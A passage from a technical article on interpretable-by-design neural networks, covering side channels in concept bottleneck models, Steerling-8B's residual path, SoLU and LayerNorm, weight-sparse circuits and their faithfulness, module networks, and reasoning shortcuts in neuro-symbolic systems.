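- **Extra unlabelled units** sit beside the concept scores, and the reader uses both. In one version, the network also computes from each image how much weight every named concept should have, so even the concepts' influence depends on something unlabelled.
- **Hybrid post-hoc models** start with an interpretable predictor that uses only the concepts. Designers then fit a second predictor to its remaining errors and add the two scores together.
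- **A class-level side channel**, which Kalampalikis and colleagues use, has one number per class and adds it only to that class's score. Ten types of clothing need only ten numbers, though ten numbers are enough to decide the answer outright.

When both paths learn together, training favours whichever one learns faster. Suppose the score for a class is the sum of a concept part and a side-channel part. With cross-entropy, the training signal for each part is proportional to p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the class is correct. If p starts at 0.5 for the correct class, the error is −0.5. If the side channel quickly raises p to 0.99, the error shrinks to −0.01, and the training signal for the concept part becomes 50 times weaker. The concept part can then stop improving long before it has learned all it could.

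The side channel will often learn faster than the path through the concept layer. The concept loss ties the concept scores to annotations, and the label predictor may have to combine several scores to get the label. The side channel can represent whatever lowers the label loss most directly, and the usual loss doesn't penalize its use.

### Measuring dependence on the side channel

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) introduces the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS). The score is the share of inputs for which a model's predicted label stays the same when the side channel's value is replaced with one that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data.

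If 930 of 1,000 test predictions stay the same, the score is 0.93. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error. For n randomly chosen inputs, the probability that the measured share differs from the true one by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% with n = 1,000 gives an ε of about 0.043, so the true score probably lies between 0.89 and 0.97. (The paper's own example gives a margin of 0.02 for 1,000 inputs, but a margin that small would take about 4,600.)

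A high score doesn't always mean that the concepts matter. If a model predicts the same class for 93% of inputs, and without its side channel predicts that class for every input, it scores 0.93 even though the concepts have no effect. The score also ignores changes in confidence that don't change the predicted label.

Debot and Marra tested five designs on two tasks. The first was predicting traits such as "young" from celebrity photographs, using concepts such as grey hair that don't fully determine the answer. The second was adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts were the digits' identities and so determined the sum. The label predictors received concept values only in rounded form, and the label loss could not adjust the concept predictor through those values. This greatly limits hidden encoding in the concept values, so the experiment mostly isolates the effect of the bypass.

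Debot and Marra give their scores only in graphs, but they report that models trained only for accuracy had low scores. This included models on the digit task whose readers were flexible enough to add the digits from the concepts alone. These models used the side channel even though they didn't need it, which is good evidence that a shortage of concepts isn't the only reason models use one.

A network can also bypass the concept layer because the reader, the part that predicts the label from the concepts, is too simple. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. No weighted sum of the two concepts gives the right answer in all four cases. A side channel can supply "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", which a linear reader only has to add. An unlabelled part of the network then does the reasoning, even though the concept list is complete.

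To reduce this dependence, Debot and Marra add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = label loss + α × concept loss + β × (difference between the predictions with and without the side channel)

On the digit task, models with flexible readers kept their high accuracy while hardly using the side channel. Models with linear readers could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. On the face task, designers could choose how much accuracy to give up. A linear reader lost little, scoring 84.75% when trained with the penalty and 84.94% without it. With the penalty, the largest weights for predicting "young" also moved from unlabelled units to concepts such as grey hair, and correcting the concepts improved accuracy more than it did without the penalty.

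### Switching the side channel off at random

Kalampalikis and colleagues apply dropout to the entire side channel, disabling it at random during training with probability p. At their recommended default of p = 0.8, the final predictor receives only the concepts about four times out of five. The signal that trains the concept part therefore can't fade just because the side channel already gives the right answer.

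They measure the result with Concept Channel Importance (CCI), the concepts' share of the model's total predictive power. Because the two paths overlap, they calculate each path's contribution by averaging what it adds alone and what it adds when the other is already present. Suppose the concepts alone reduce the loss by 1.4 nats, the side channel alone by 2.0, and both together by 2.2. The concepts then contribute (1.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.8 nats and the side channel contributes (2.0 + 0.8) / 2 = 1.4, so CCI is 0.8 / 2.2, or about 0.36.

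Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping CCI above 0.5. With almost no dropout, their models fell below that. With enough dropout to stay above it, their model classified 92.4% of the clothing correctly with the incomplete concept list, compared with 57.1% for the same design without a side channel. The side-channel values varied a lot for shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts can't identify, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which they can. The side channel therefore mostly supplied information that the concept list lacked.

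Still, 0.5 is a lenient threshold. The true concepts supported only 60.0% accuracy on the clothing, so on roughly a third of the pictures the right answer depended on something no concept describes. On the bird photographs, a model trained with p at 0.8 stayed above the threshold even with about 90% of the attributes removed, while one trained with p at 0.1 fell below it once about 40% were removed.

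Dropout is also limited because it trains the concepts to predict well when the side channel is off, but doesn't penalize the model for giving a different answer when the side channel is on. In Debot and Marra's comparison on the faces, dropout raised the independence score only as far as it could without reducing accuracy, and their penalty raised it further. They also trained the concept part to predict the label by itself, with the side channel adding a correction, much as in a hybrid post-hoc model, but this raised the score only slightly.

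An open side channel might at least remove the incentive to hide information in the concept scores. Kalampalikis and colleagues' results are mixed, although they report that adding one consistently improved concept accuracy and suggest that the model no longer had to trade accurate concepts for accurate labels. When they added a side channel to an ordinary concept bottleneck, concept accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.8% on the bird dataset. It fell from 96.7% to 96.1% on the clothing dataset with missing concepts, where removing that trade-off should help most.

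### Keeping the two paths independent

Other designers try to limit the side channel to information that the concepts leave out. Correcting a concept is then more effective, because the side channel can't keep supplying the old value.

Debot and Marra argue that a side channel's independence from the concepts is neither sufficient nor necessary for a model to depend on those concepts. In a bird model with no leg-colour concept, a side channel that carries only leg colour may be completely independent of the concepts and still determine every prediction. The case against necessity comes from a design they tested that uses its side channel to select which of several logical rules to apply to the concepts. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the task, a side channel independent of them can only select a rule at random, and accuracy falls sharply.

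They make a similar objection to the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues, which estimates how much of the information about the label the concepts contain. A linear reader could put zero weight on every concept and all its weight on one unlabelled unit. If that unit was computed from information the concepts also contain, the completeness score would be perfect even though changing a concept would not change the answer.

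### Language models with concept layers

No list of concepts covers everything a language model needs to predict the next word, so concept-layer language models usually include an unlabelled component. CB-LLM, the system in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), passes the internal vector of a pretrained model through a concept layer and, in parallel, through an unsupervised layer that supplies broader context. If the unsupervised layer also carried the concepts, changing a concept score might have little effect on the output. CB-LLM therefore uses adversarial training to make the concepts hard to detect in the unsupervised layer.

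This makes the generated text easier to steer, but training against a detector may only produce a layer that evades it. The training also does not limit how much the layer contributes to the output in other ways.

The company Guide Labs has taken the idea furthest with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that it trained from scratch. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an early version that cut the direct path from the model's final vector to its word scores. A concept module rebuilt the vector from a weighted sum of labelled concepts and a weighted sum of unlabelled ones, and only the rebuilt vector reached the output. They noted that larger networks have more capacity to "route around bottlenecks", but found that the labelled and unlabelled parts became more independent as the models grew. The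 concept module lowered accuracy only slightly.

Even in that version, the unlabelled part was a side channel. Training pushed it to equal what remained of the original vector after subtracting the labelled concepts.

The released model has a third part, called the residual. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define it by subtraction:

residual = original vector − labelled part − unlabelled part

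vector sent to the output = labelled part + unlabelled part + residual

The three parts always add up to the original vector, so each word's score splits exactly into three contributions. The split alone doesn't restrict what reaches the output, because the residual acts as a skip connection around the concept module. Lowering a concept score changes the output only if the residual stays fixed. If the program recomputes the residual after the edit, the residual cancels the change.

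Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because removing it hurt the model. At about 1.5 billion parameters, a model trained without the residual scored about 0.31 on HellaSwag, while one trained with it scored 0.36. HellaSwag is a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, so guessing scores 0.25.

This seems to conflict with the small drop in performance that Ismail and colleagues reported after cutting the direct path, possibly because the later design compressed the unlabelled part to save memory. That part could vary in only 256 independent directions, while the test model's full vector had 2,304 numbers. An unlabelled part with more capacity could have carried most of what the residual carries.

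Guide Labs applied dropout to the residual during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, to discourage its use. The table below gives Guide Labs' own measurements of the concept module's share of the word scores on text the model had not seen in training. The last column gives the statistical overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts, where lower is better.

| Stage of training | Share from the concept module | Overlap between labelled and unlabelled parts |
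|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.851 | 1.907 |
| After mid-training | 0.876 | 1.546 |
| After instruction training | 0.893 | 2.863 |

The share includes 101,196 unlabelled concepts as well as 33,732 labelled ones, so it is an upper limit on how much passes through the labelled concepts. The unlabelled part seems to matter a good deal, because compressing it in the smaller test model reduced the module's share from about 0.90 to about 0.80. The share can also rise simply because the unlabelled part gets better at copying what would otherwise be in the residual.

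Another weakness of the formula for the share is that it adds up the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. Suppose the labelled concepts add 10 to a word's score, the unlabelled ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1. The module's share is 19/20, or 0.95, yet the residual provides half of the final score of 2.

Removing the residual from the finished model is a more direct test than the share of how much the model depends on it. According to the release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), removing it had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that the finished model doesn't depend heavily on the residual, at least for those tasks. The result is consistent with the harm from training without a residual if the residual mainly helps the network learn, as skip connections do elsewhere. But the test leaves the unlabelled concepts in place, so it doesn't show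 how well the model would do with the labelled ones alone.

To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the annotated ones during pretraining, at first every time and later half the time. In a small model, they also compared this schedule with one that phased out the replacement completely. This comparison bears on whether the labelled concepts keep their meaning.

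The two models did equally well on the language benchmarks but differed in how well the words each concept promoted matched its name. Another language model rated this match on a scale from 1 to 5, and the rating reached about 3.7 with the replacement but stalled near 2.6 without it. When the word loss could act on the predicted concepts all the time, their link to their names weakened, and the benchmark scores did not reveal it. Timing seems to matter, because when Guide Labs phased out the replacement in the full-size model only after pretraining, the rating held steady, at 3.73 before and 3.77 after.

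## SoLU: an activation function meant to make neurons readable

In concept layers, designers name the units in advance. They can also leave the units unnamed and change the network's arithmetic so that each neuron is more likely to represent one recognisable thing, which people can then try to identify. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic tried this with an activation function called SoLU. Many more neurons looked readable, but a change the researchers made to restore performance also let the network keep using features they couldn't easily see.

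### More features than neurons

A neuron in a language model produces one number, its activation, for each token. Ideally, a large activation would mean one thing, such as "this passage is about music", but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to cats' heads and paws and to the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share. Each feature is then a pattern across several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several patterns. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list of numbers h and then recover it:

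h = Wx

recovered x = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the pattern for one feature, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The network had to represent five features using only two numbers. It kept only the two most important features if all five were always active, but represented more than two if features were usually inactive.

Suppose the five patterns point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When one feature is fully on, each of its two neighbours reads as 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) instead of 0. A slightly negative b removes this false signal, as long as few features are on at once. If each feature is on half the time, at least one of the other four is on with it 94% of the time. If each is on 1% of the time, this falls to about 4%, and the three extra features are worth the occasional error.

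Task pressure alone therefore rewards superposition, and a constraint that prevents it should make a network perform worse.

### Making neurons compete

Many language models pass each neuron's value x through a function called GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x) and treats every neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the sigmoid with softmax, which depends on all the neurons in the layer:

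SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Softmax converts the values into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives most of the total to the largest. A feature with its own neuron is almost unchanged, so (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes (3.79, 0, 0, 0). If a feature is spread evenly over four neurons, it shrinks to a quarter of its size, and (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). This should encourage the network to give important features their own neurons.

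To test this, some of the researchers looked at 60 random neurons from each of five SoLU models and five ordinary models of the same sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers. In the largest model, which had 64 layers and about 50 billion weights, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without it. Since 60 neurons from each version were examined, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that neurons in larger models may represent subtler ideas that take more than two minutes to recognise.

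With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. The researchers then added a LayerNorm, a standard rescaling step, after SoLU, which closed the gap. At every size from 10 million to 50 billion weights, the new models performed like ordinary ones between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large. The results on readable neurons above come from models with this extra step.

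### How LayerNorm let the features back in

LayerNorm subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the whole list by a positive number therefore doesn't change the result. If SoLU shrinks an entire list because a feature is spread over many neurons, LayerNorm enlarges it again. (The figures below leave out the trained scaling that usually follows.)

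| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1.0, −1.0, 1.0, −1.0) |

SoLU increases the ratio between the two largest entries from 4 to 8.6, and LayerNorm then reduces it to 1.7. In both rows, the final numbers are exactly what LayerNorm would have produced without SoLU.

The same point holds for any input. The denominator of softmax is one positive number that divides every entry, so LayerNorm cancels it:

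LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The denominator makes a spread-out feature look small but has no effect on the model's output. It affects what people see because the researchers inspected the activations before LayerNorm, while the next part of the network receives them after it. Shrinking a signal removes no information unless something also adds noise, as the bird network's faint wing scores showed.

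SoLU still has an effect when large and small values occur together. If the input is (4, 2, 0, 0), LayerNorm alone leaves the second neuron 1.21 above the last two, but applying SoLU first reduces the gap to 0.16. The researchers suggest that these models have two tiers of features: those with their own neurons, which dominate whenever they are active, and those spread across many neurons, which matter mainly when no feature from the first tier is present.

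To look for the second tier, Elhage and colleagues compared passages that activated a neuron at various strengths, before and after LayerNorm. After LayerNorm, neurons that had seemed readable responded to many more passages that didn't fit their apparent meaning, especially at weak activations. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to detect the words "left" and "right", and found the same pattern. He did this informally and knew which examples were which, so the result is only suggestive. Performance also recovered with LayerNorm, which fits the theory, though LayerNorm may have helped partly by making training easier, the original reason for adding it.

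The readability test was badly suited to detecting this because it used only the strongest activations, while the hidden features would mostly appear in the weak ones. In a later note on the paper, the researchers say they have become more pessimistic about the measure, particularly for models designed to make strong activations readable. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU may not account for all of the improvement.

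The researchers still considered SoLU a net gain because it helped them understand neurons in the first layer, where they had previously made almost no progress. But they warned that people who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had seen every feature.

Researchers, rather than gradient descent, added the LayerNorm, and they kept it because the models performed better. Training could then use it to get around the constraint. Designers who try several versions and keep the best performer are also selecting for ways around their own constraint, even if nobody notices what the change does. Commercial pressure to favour performance is strong, since the researchers doubted that companies would spend millions of dollars more on training just to get a readable model of equal ability. Guide Labs similarly kept an unlabelled path in its concept model because removing it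 hurt performance.

### Removing connections instead

OpenAI researchers accepted a much larger loss of efficiency in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Spreading a feature over many neurons takes many connections, so a network with few connections has less room for superposition.

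The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing whether to close text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of neurons and other internal channels, that could do the task alone. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation and required a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which suggests the model needed it.

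The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for its type. A later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

The researchers used a second circuit to make a prediction they could test on the whole model. This circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The whole model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. These failures are better evidence than the circuit's size, because nobody had chosen the circuit for its ability to predict them.

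Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors work much faster on solid blocks of numbers than on scattered ones. Gao and colleagues had not scaled the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Some neurons also remained polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

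### Whether the circuits do the work

A small circuit can perform a task without being the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models yield smaller circuits. He then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

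In another test, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence. Drori ran the search on sentences that always named one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits did this and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of the same-gender sentences, so it must have been using a different method.

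LayerNorm caused some of the trouble here too. Removing most of a network shrinks the signal that reaches the final LayerNorm, which then enlarges what is left. A few nodes that contributed little in the full model can therefore determine the answer in the reduced one. When Drori fixed LayerNorm's scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. This didn't fully solve the problem, because in one of the two models he compared, the new circuits did worse on sentences with two people of the same gender.

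Drori blames the search and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. His results also don't transfer exactly to OpenAI's circuits, because he set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average values. He chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits fell short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which replacing the values of supposedly irrelevant nodes with their values on other inputs should not affect the result.

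In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the search by studying one weight at a time in the complete model. They removed a weight, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On new text, 15% of the non-zero weights reliably passed in OpenAI's model and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% in Drori's ordinary model of the same design.

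This is good evidence that sparse training itself makes a difference. The rules could describe only nearby words, so the test probably missed some readable weights. But even a rule that passes explains only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

### Letting only eight neurons fire

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a more recent design in which neurons compete, as in SoLU, but with a hard cut-off. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, keeps only the eight largest of each layer's 8,192 neuron activations and sets the rest to zero. Later rescaling can't restore the zeroed activations the way LayerNorm restored SoLU's small values. The smaller of the eight remaining activations could still carry extra information.

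A language model tested readability by writing a description of each neuron and using it to predict which new passages would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the model with limited activity, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50%. An ordinary model with as many neurons reached only 66.7%, so most of the improvement came from the limit on activity. The limited model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary model to achieve the same loss.

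Korznikov and colleagues also found small circuits for individual predictions, with a median of 12 neurons. In one example, keeping only 11 neurons preserved 95% of the probability the model gave to the word "eat", and removing them cut that probability to a fifth. But they too set the other neurons to zero when searching for those that preserved the answer, so Drori's objection may apply. The model is also tiny, and SoLU's advantage had mostly disappeared in the largest SoLU model.

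Finally, they trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers with 8,192. The imitation was fairly accurate, but each neuron in the smaller layer mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. One combined a signal for body parts with another for expressions of time.

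## Networks built from modules: right answers from modules that do not do their named jobs

SoLU and sparse training leave people to work out what each neuron does. Designers of a neural module network instead give each part a named job in advance, such as finding objects or counting them, and connect the parts in an order people can follow. Training then mostly rewards the final answer, and that reward doesn't require any part to do the job it is named for.

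### Finding dogs and counting them

Suppose a network must decide whether the sentence "All the dogs are black" is true of some pictures. A parser turns the sentence into a program:

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

To test a sentence claiming that all the dogs in the pictures are black, the find module should pick out every dog, and the filter module should keep only the black ones. The sentence is true if the number of dogs equals the number of black dogs. An object detector first draws boxes around things in the pictures. Find and filter then each give every box a probability of belonging in their output, so a person can check every step.

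In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) show a case where the final answer is right although the `find` module misses one of the dogs. They attribute this to the `find` and `filter` modules having merged into a single step.

To measure how common such failures were, the researchers gave the network correct programs, so that parser errors wouldn't count against the modules. For 536 examples, annotators drew boxes around what each module should have picked out. The researchers compared these with the boxes that the module gave a probability above 0.5 and calculated an F1 score. The best possible score was 0.89, because the detector didn't propose a suitable box for everything. An ordinary network without modules reached 71.7% accuracy on the same task.

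| Version of the network | Accuracy (%) | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible count module | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Count module that only adds probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Small count module | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Small count module, words without context | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Small count module, find and filter pretrained | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Small count module, both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The flexible count module receives the boxes' visual features as well as their probabilities, so it can find the objects itself. In one example, the find module gave most boxes meaningless probabilities, but the count module still output the correct answer, three. A module that only adds probabilities has no weights to train, so its count can be right only if the earlier modules supply suitable probabilities. But adding counts an object twice when two boxes overlap on it, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability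 of 5% each as one object. The small count module uses fewer than 300 weights to correct for these errors.

The words given to a module can also include information meant for another module. In "red car", the network's vector for "car" reflects the word "red" beside it, so find[car] can return just the red cars and leave filter with nothing to remove. Subramanian and colleagues prevented this by hiding the other words when computing the vector. They also pretrained find and filter directly on their jobs, using labelled boxes from another dataset.

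With both changes, the modules scored just over half of the maximum, and accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower than the flexible version's. Some of the remaining errors are probably just failures to recognize objects. The find module averaged 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the data, and 0.05 for safety pins.

A second network answered questions about written passages, such as which touchdown in a football game was the longest. The researchers scored modules on how much probability they gave to the words annotators had marked, with lower scores meaning more probability. Directly supervising the modules that find numbers and dates improved the module score from 11.2 to 6.5, and answer quality rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Removing the sorting and comparison modules worsened answers and gave a module score of 8.4. Without a module for picking the maximum, find[touchdown] has to return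 the longest touchdown instead of all of them.

They also tested a catch-all module that bypasses the modular structure by answering directly from the passage. In networks trained without example programs, adding it raised answer quality from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened the module score from 6.9 to 9.5 (lower is better).

The evidence is mixed on whether modules that do their named jobs help a network cope with new kinds of question. On pictures, the network with the least faithful modules tended to cope best. On text, direct supervision raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3 when training used questions about maximums and testing used questions about minimums.

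### Swapping zero and one

In the picture network, the modules could depart from their named jobs partly because they received extra information from visual features or the context of a word. Meaning shift can also happen without this extra information. The clearest cases come from neuro-symbolic systems, in which a network recognises concepts and fixed logical rules compute the answer from them.

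Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits, one at a time, and a rule adds them. Training supplies only the correct sum. If every training pair consists of one 0 and one 1, the sum is always 1. Write r(0) for the label the network gives to pictures of 0, and r(1) for the label it gives to pictures of 1. Training requires only that

r(0) + r(1) = 1

Digits can't be negative, so there are two solutions. The network can label both digits correctly, or it can label every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Both solutions give the same loss, and more pictures of the same pairs would not change that. If the starting weights treat the two labels alike, about half of all training runs should end with the swap.

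Adding the pair 0 + 0 = 0 does help. It requires r(0) + r(0) = 0, so r(0) must be 0 and r(1) must be 1. A network with swapped labels would give this sum as 2.

This works only because the network processes each digit separately. If it receives both pictures at once, it can label (0, 0) correctly and still label (0, 1) as (1, 0). When training includes both (0, 1) and (1, 0), four labellings fit all the sums, but only one is correct.

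Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. It fits the training answers as well as any solution can, but its concepts differ from the true ones. They count the solutions in which each combination of true concepts always gets the same labels, assuming that the picture determines the true concepts and that those determine the answer:

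number of solutions = number of maps α for which rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every g in the training data

Here g is a combination of true concepts and α(g) is the combination of concepts the network outputs for it. One solution is intended, so shortcuts of this kind exist whenever there is more than one. The number of solutions depends on the rules, the combinations that appear in training, the loss, and the maps the network's design allows.

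Suppose a network must answer whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd. The answer is "yes" for four of the eight combinations and "no" for the other four. If the network can learn any map from inputs to concepts, it can label each combination as any of the four with the same answer and still be right. That allows 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 solutions, even when training includes every combination. A reconstruction penalty, which requires the network to rebuild its input from the concepts, forces different combinations to get different labels and leaves 4! × 4! = 576 solutions. If a single small network reads each bit separately, only the intended solution remains.

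Marconato and colleagues tested this with three neuro-symbolic systems, collecting 30 well-trained networks from each. All of the networks learned a shortcut on the three-bit task. On sums of two digits, between 83% and 100% did, even though training covered all 100 digit pairs. None learned a shortcut when they processed each input separately.

### Ten digits read as three

Separate reading is not enough when combinations are missing from training. In another test, the researchers used only 16 of the 100 digit pairs and never paired an even digit with an odd one. The even digits appeared in these sums, in either order:

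0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12

If the network reads 8 as t, it must read 4 as 12 − t, 6 as t − 2, 2 as 10 − t and 0 as 8 − t. All these labels are between 0 and 9 when t is from 3 to 8, so six labellings fit. (The paper gives the number as seven.) The odd digits appeared in sums with the same four totals and have six labellings of their own.

With t = 5, the network reads 0 and 6 as 3, 2 and 8 as 5, and 4 as 7. It can give the odd digits the same three labels, reading 1 and 5 as 3, 3 and 7 as 5, and 9 as 7. It then gets every training sum right while misreading every digit. In the runs with the best answers, two of the three systems used only three labels for the ten digits.

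The table gives F1 scores for the digits as percentages. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all digit pairs that give the right sum, and Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Semantic Loss penalises digits that contradict the sum, but a separate trained layer predicts the sum. The entropy term rewards a network for using all ten labels about equally often.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
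|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

With nothing added, the systems scored between 85.1 and 99.3 on the sums, so these scores showed little of how poor the digit predictions were.

Labels for 4 and 9 alone failed in two systems and helped only a little in the third, although they should have been sufficient. Reading 4 correctly forces t to be 8, which determines all the even digits, and reading 9 correctly determines the odd ones. The formula gives the number of solutions that exist, but training may not reach any of them. The entropy term probably helped because it penalises the three-label solution.

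Training on a second rule for the same digits worked better. In a test with the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), a network can get every sum right by reading 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. It can't get every product right that way, because it would compute 0 × 2 as 1 × 1 and answer 1 instead of 0. Networks trained on sums alone had digit scores at or near zero, while all three systems scored above 98 when trained on sums and products together. Finding a suitable second task outside arithmetic is difficult.

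Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on driving scenes, which are harder. They trained it to choose actions such as "stop" from 21 concepts, including red lights and people on the road. Because either of these means "stop", the network can confuse them and still choose the right action. It scored 71.4 on actions but only 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. The confusion would become dangerous if someone reused the concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance might then drive on when a pedestrian is in the way.

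### Newer remedies and checks

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a review by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), reports that no remedy tried on the driving data removes every shortcut. Even concept labels do not, and in the worst case they would have to cover every combination of concepts to do so.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the labelling needed. Its networks recognise a concept by how close an input lies to the average of a few labelled examples. According to the review, this method removed shortcuts on arithmetic and simple logic tasks, but not on the driving scenes. The method assumes that examples of the same concept form a cluster inside the network, which is a strong assumption for a concept such as "obstacle on the road".

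Takemura and Inoue (2026) found in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* that how designers connect the rules to the network also matters. Their method puts the rules and constraints into a single matrix that works with gradient descent.

Designers can also look for shortcuts before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use a program to search for any labelling, other than the intended one, that satisfies all the constraints. If it finds one, a repair procedure adds constraints until only the intended labelling is left. Checking only for swaps of two labels can miss shortcuts in which three or more labels rotate among themselves.

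The search can be slow. Confirming that a proposed shortcut fits the rules is quick, but proving that no shortcut exists is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. The search also works only on systems whose rules are written out.

### Why leakage tests can miss a swap

A leakage test would not detect that a network swaps 0 and 1. The true digit determines the network's label and vice versa, so both carry the same information about the answer and about other digits. CTL, ICL and Makonnen's measure would therefore all be zero.

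The three-label solution carries less information than the true digits, so a test for extra information can miss it too. A measure of how many concepts the network has merged would catch it, but Marconato and colleagues point out in their review that this measure can't detect a one-to-one swap. Reconstruction can't detect a swap either, because if the network consistently labels 0s as "1", a picture of a 0 is just as easy to rebuild from that label.

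Comparing the labels with human annotations exposes the swap at once, since every digit is wrong. Correcting a single digit by hand can also expose it. The swapped network reads the pair (0, 1) as (1, 0), so correcting the first digit to 0 changes the sum from 1 to 0. Renaming the labels easily repairs a clean swap, but it can't separate digits that the network has merged.

Without annotations, designers can train several networks and compare their concepts. If the networks answer equally well but label the same picture differently, at least one is labeling it wrongly. Agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

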